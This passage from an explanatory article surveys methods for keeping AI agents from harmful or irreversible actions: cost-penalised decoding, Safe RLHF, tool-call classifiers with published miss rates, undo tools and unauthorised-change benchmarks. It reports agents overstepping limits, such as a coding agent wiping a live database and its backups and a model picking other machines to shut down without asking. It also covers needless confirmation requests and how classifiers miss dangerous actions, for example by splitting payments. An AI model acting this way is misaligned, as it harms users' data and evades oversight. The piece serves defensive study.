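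Using a predictor trained to output the average risk would suppress a mostly harmless command before the agent reached the dangerous choice, because the average risk of the unfinished command is 5% and exp(−20 × 0.05) is 0.37. The predictor has to estimate the average of the exponential instead, which requires accurate forecasts from unfinished text.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents LARA, a practical method in this family. LARA leaves the language model frozen and trades off reward against cost in the decoder, which picks tokens. As with any score penalty, a designer can change the trade-off without retraining the model.

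### Training with a separate cost model

The alternative is to change the model itself. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on the scores of a single reward model. Safe RLHF, which Dai and others introduced in 2024, instead collects separate judgements of which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains how the second set trains a cost model c. If y and z are two answers to the same question, the model assumes that a person judges y more harmful with probability

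1 / (1 + exp(−[c(y) − c(z)]))

A cost difference of 2 means people would call the higher-cost answer more harmful 88% of the time. Training then maximises the language model's reward subject to a limit on its expected cost, with a Lagrange multiplier as the penalty weight.

The method limits the average cost of answers because the ideal, keeping every possible answer below the limit, is hard to enforce with neural networks. Costs can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. With a limit of 0, for example, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. Comparisons also determine only differences in cost, so someone still has to decide where to set zero.

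Later methods change different parts of this design. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a training batch exceeds the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images, and adjusts the multiplier using a moving average of the cost. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. SafeDPO simplifies training by using supervised learning, which addresses the practical complaint that Safe RLHF requires training three large models.

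These cost models judge the text of an answer, but for an agent, the cost has to reflect what its tool calls did. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. To train GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This teaches the model about one kind of damage but gives it no direct training on payments or emails.

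### Classifiers that hold back tool calls

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier decides whether a tool call may run. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. For all other calls, a fast first stage flags suspicious ones, and a slower second stage reasons about them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe.

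If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. This resembles redrawing from a masked policy, except that the refusal also changes what the model proposes next. The program turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the agent can't keep retrying indefinitely.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
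|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the repository's history.

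Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the risky actions in a study of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about running software systems. Many got through as file edits, which skip the classifier. Anthropic allows these because version control can restore the files, but restoring a file doesn't necessarily undo the effects of the edit, since another program may already have acted on a changed configuration file. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because one used actions from ordinary work and the other concentrated on unclear permissions. The gap does show how much a miss rate depends on which cases are chosen and which actions are counted.

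Fixed rules avoid some of these judgements. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions Progent, which grants each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls that are hard to reverse. Claude Code's classifier should also never approve certain categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. Rules are easier to enforce on structured calls. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a typed call names its operation and arguments, so software can check them before the call runs, and that this is harder when the agent works through a graphical screen.

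### Tools with undo and preview

A designer can also make the action itself less irreversible. Suppose a tool keeps deleted data for seven days and people notice 90% of wrong deletions in that time. Irreversibility then drops from 1 to about 0.1, and with a weight of 40 the penalty drops from 40 to about 4. The agent can do more useful work at the same weight because most of its wrong deletions can be undone.

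An action can be undone only if the means of undoing it survives the action. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and that PocketOS's customers lost reservations. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, so one call deleted both, and that the agent's access token had broad permissions. The most recent usable backup was three months old. In a post quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the founder complained that the cloud provider's interface required no confirmation.

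The story comes mainly from the founder's account. The agent's widely quoted confession is little evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake can write a plausible explanation whatever the cause. The faults in the storage and the permissions are more informative, because they would have made any wrong deletion just as destructive.

A tool can also provide a preview that lists what a command would delete, so the classifier or the user can judge the actual targets before it runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and stopped processes running on those machines. Uncommitted work on one of them may have been lost. Comparing the names in the request with those in a preview would have caught the substitution.

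Some actions can't be undone. An email can be held in an outbox for a minute, but once the recipient has read it, the sender can't take back the information.

### How often agents cause unwanted changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked whether the agent achieved the goal in each run and whether it changed anything without authorisation. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. A test that measures only success would miss the unauthorised changes in those successful runs.

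Ambiguous requests had a violation rate of 38.8%, while the other kinds of trap averaged 8.4%. These figures imply that ambiguous tasks made up a little over a fifth of the benchmark but produced more than half of the violations. Asking a question is therefore most valuable when the request has several plausible meanings. An unauthorised change can sometimes be reversed, so these rates don't measure permanent damage.

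*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test, ToolEmu (2024), in which a language model simulated the tools so that agents could do no real damage. The safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. The fall from 23.9% to 15.2% does not show progress, because the tasks differ too much.

OpenAI's own test places a user's edits in the agent's way and checks whether they survive:

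| Model | Preserved the edits | Preserved them and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

The second column is needed because an agent that did nothing would score 100% in the first. If both columns cover the same runs, Sol preserved the edits but failed the task in 39% of them. The test is deliberately difficult, so 17% is not the rate at which Sol overwrites work in normal use. The Decoder reports that OpenAI knew of only "a handful" of deletions like those Sottiaux described. Sottiaux said they happened most often when the agent had full access and ran outside its sandbox, the restricted environment that normally limits what it can change.

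Newer models seem to act more safely. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Tenten, a software vendor, reports that the rates of unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal computer-use test were 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra, and that an automatic reviewer reduced them to 4.3% and 1.8%. If those second-hand figures are right, the reviewer prevented about 80% of Sol's unintended behaviour but only 25% of Astra's, perhaps because the mistakes Astra still makes are harder to recognise.

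Caution has drawbacks for language-model agents too. OpenAI's developer guide warns that Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. The GPT-5.6 card also introduces a test environment for needless confirmation requests, which it treats as a way of avoiding the task.

### Harm spread over several steps

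*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a sequence of permitted calls can add up to an outcome that nobody would permit. If payments under 100 dollars need no approval, an agent can spend 4,500 dollars without approval by making 50 payments of 90 dollars.

Reversibility can disappear in the same way. Deleting either a database or its only backup looks recoverable while the other exists, but an agent that deletes both loses all the data. An estimator that scores each command from its text alone will miss this, while one that checks whether another copy exists at that moment will give the second deletion an irreversibility of 1.

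Anthropic's classifier handles some of these cases by judging a chain of joined commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does. When the steps are further apart, the program has to keep running totals of money spent, records deleted and data sent out, and calculate the penalty from the new total, not just the latest step. Small risks also need a running total because they add up over a long task.

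### Approvals that nobody reads

Asking a person is a safe option only if the person reads the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. It replaced one ordinary request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

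Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making the classifier the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than people working on their own code. But the decline over a session is hard to explain that way, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Data from real use point in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These data are harder to interpret because people may choose manual approval for riskier work and because flagged sessions aren't typical.

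Users pay attention to some approval requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans come up less often and describe decisions that the user cares about, so it is better to ask for approval of a plan than of each command.

A classifier can also raise the share of approval requests that involve dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. If a person has to approve every action, one request in 1,000 involves a dangerous one. If the person reviews only the actions the classifier flags, and its published error rates hold, they see about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, so one request in six involves a dangerous action. The other two dangerous actions run without review.
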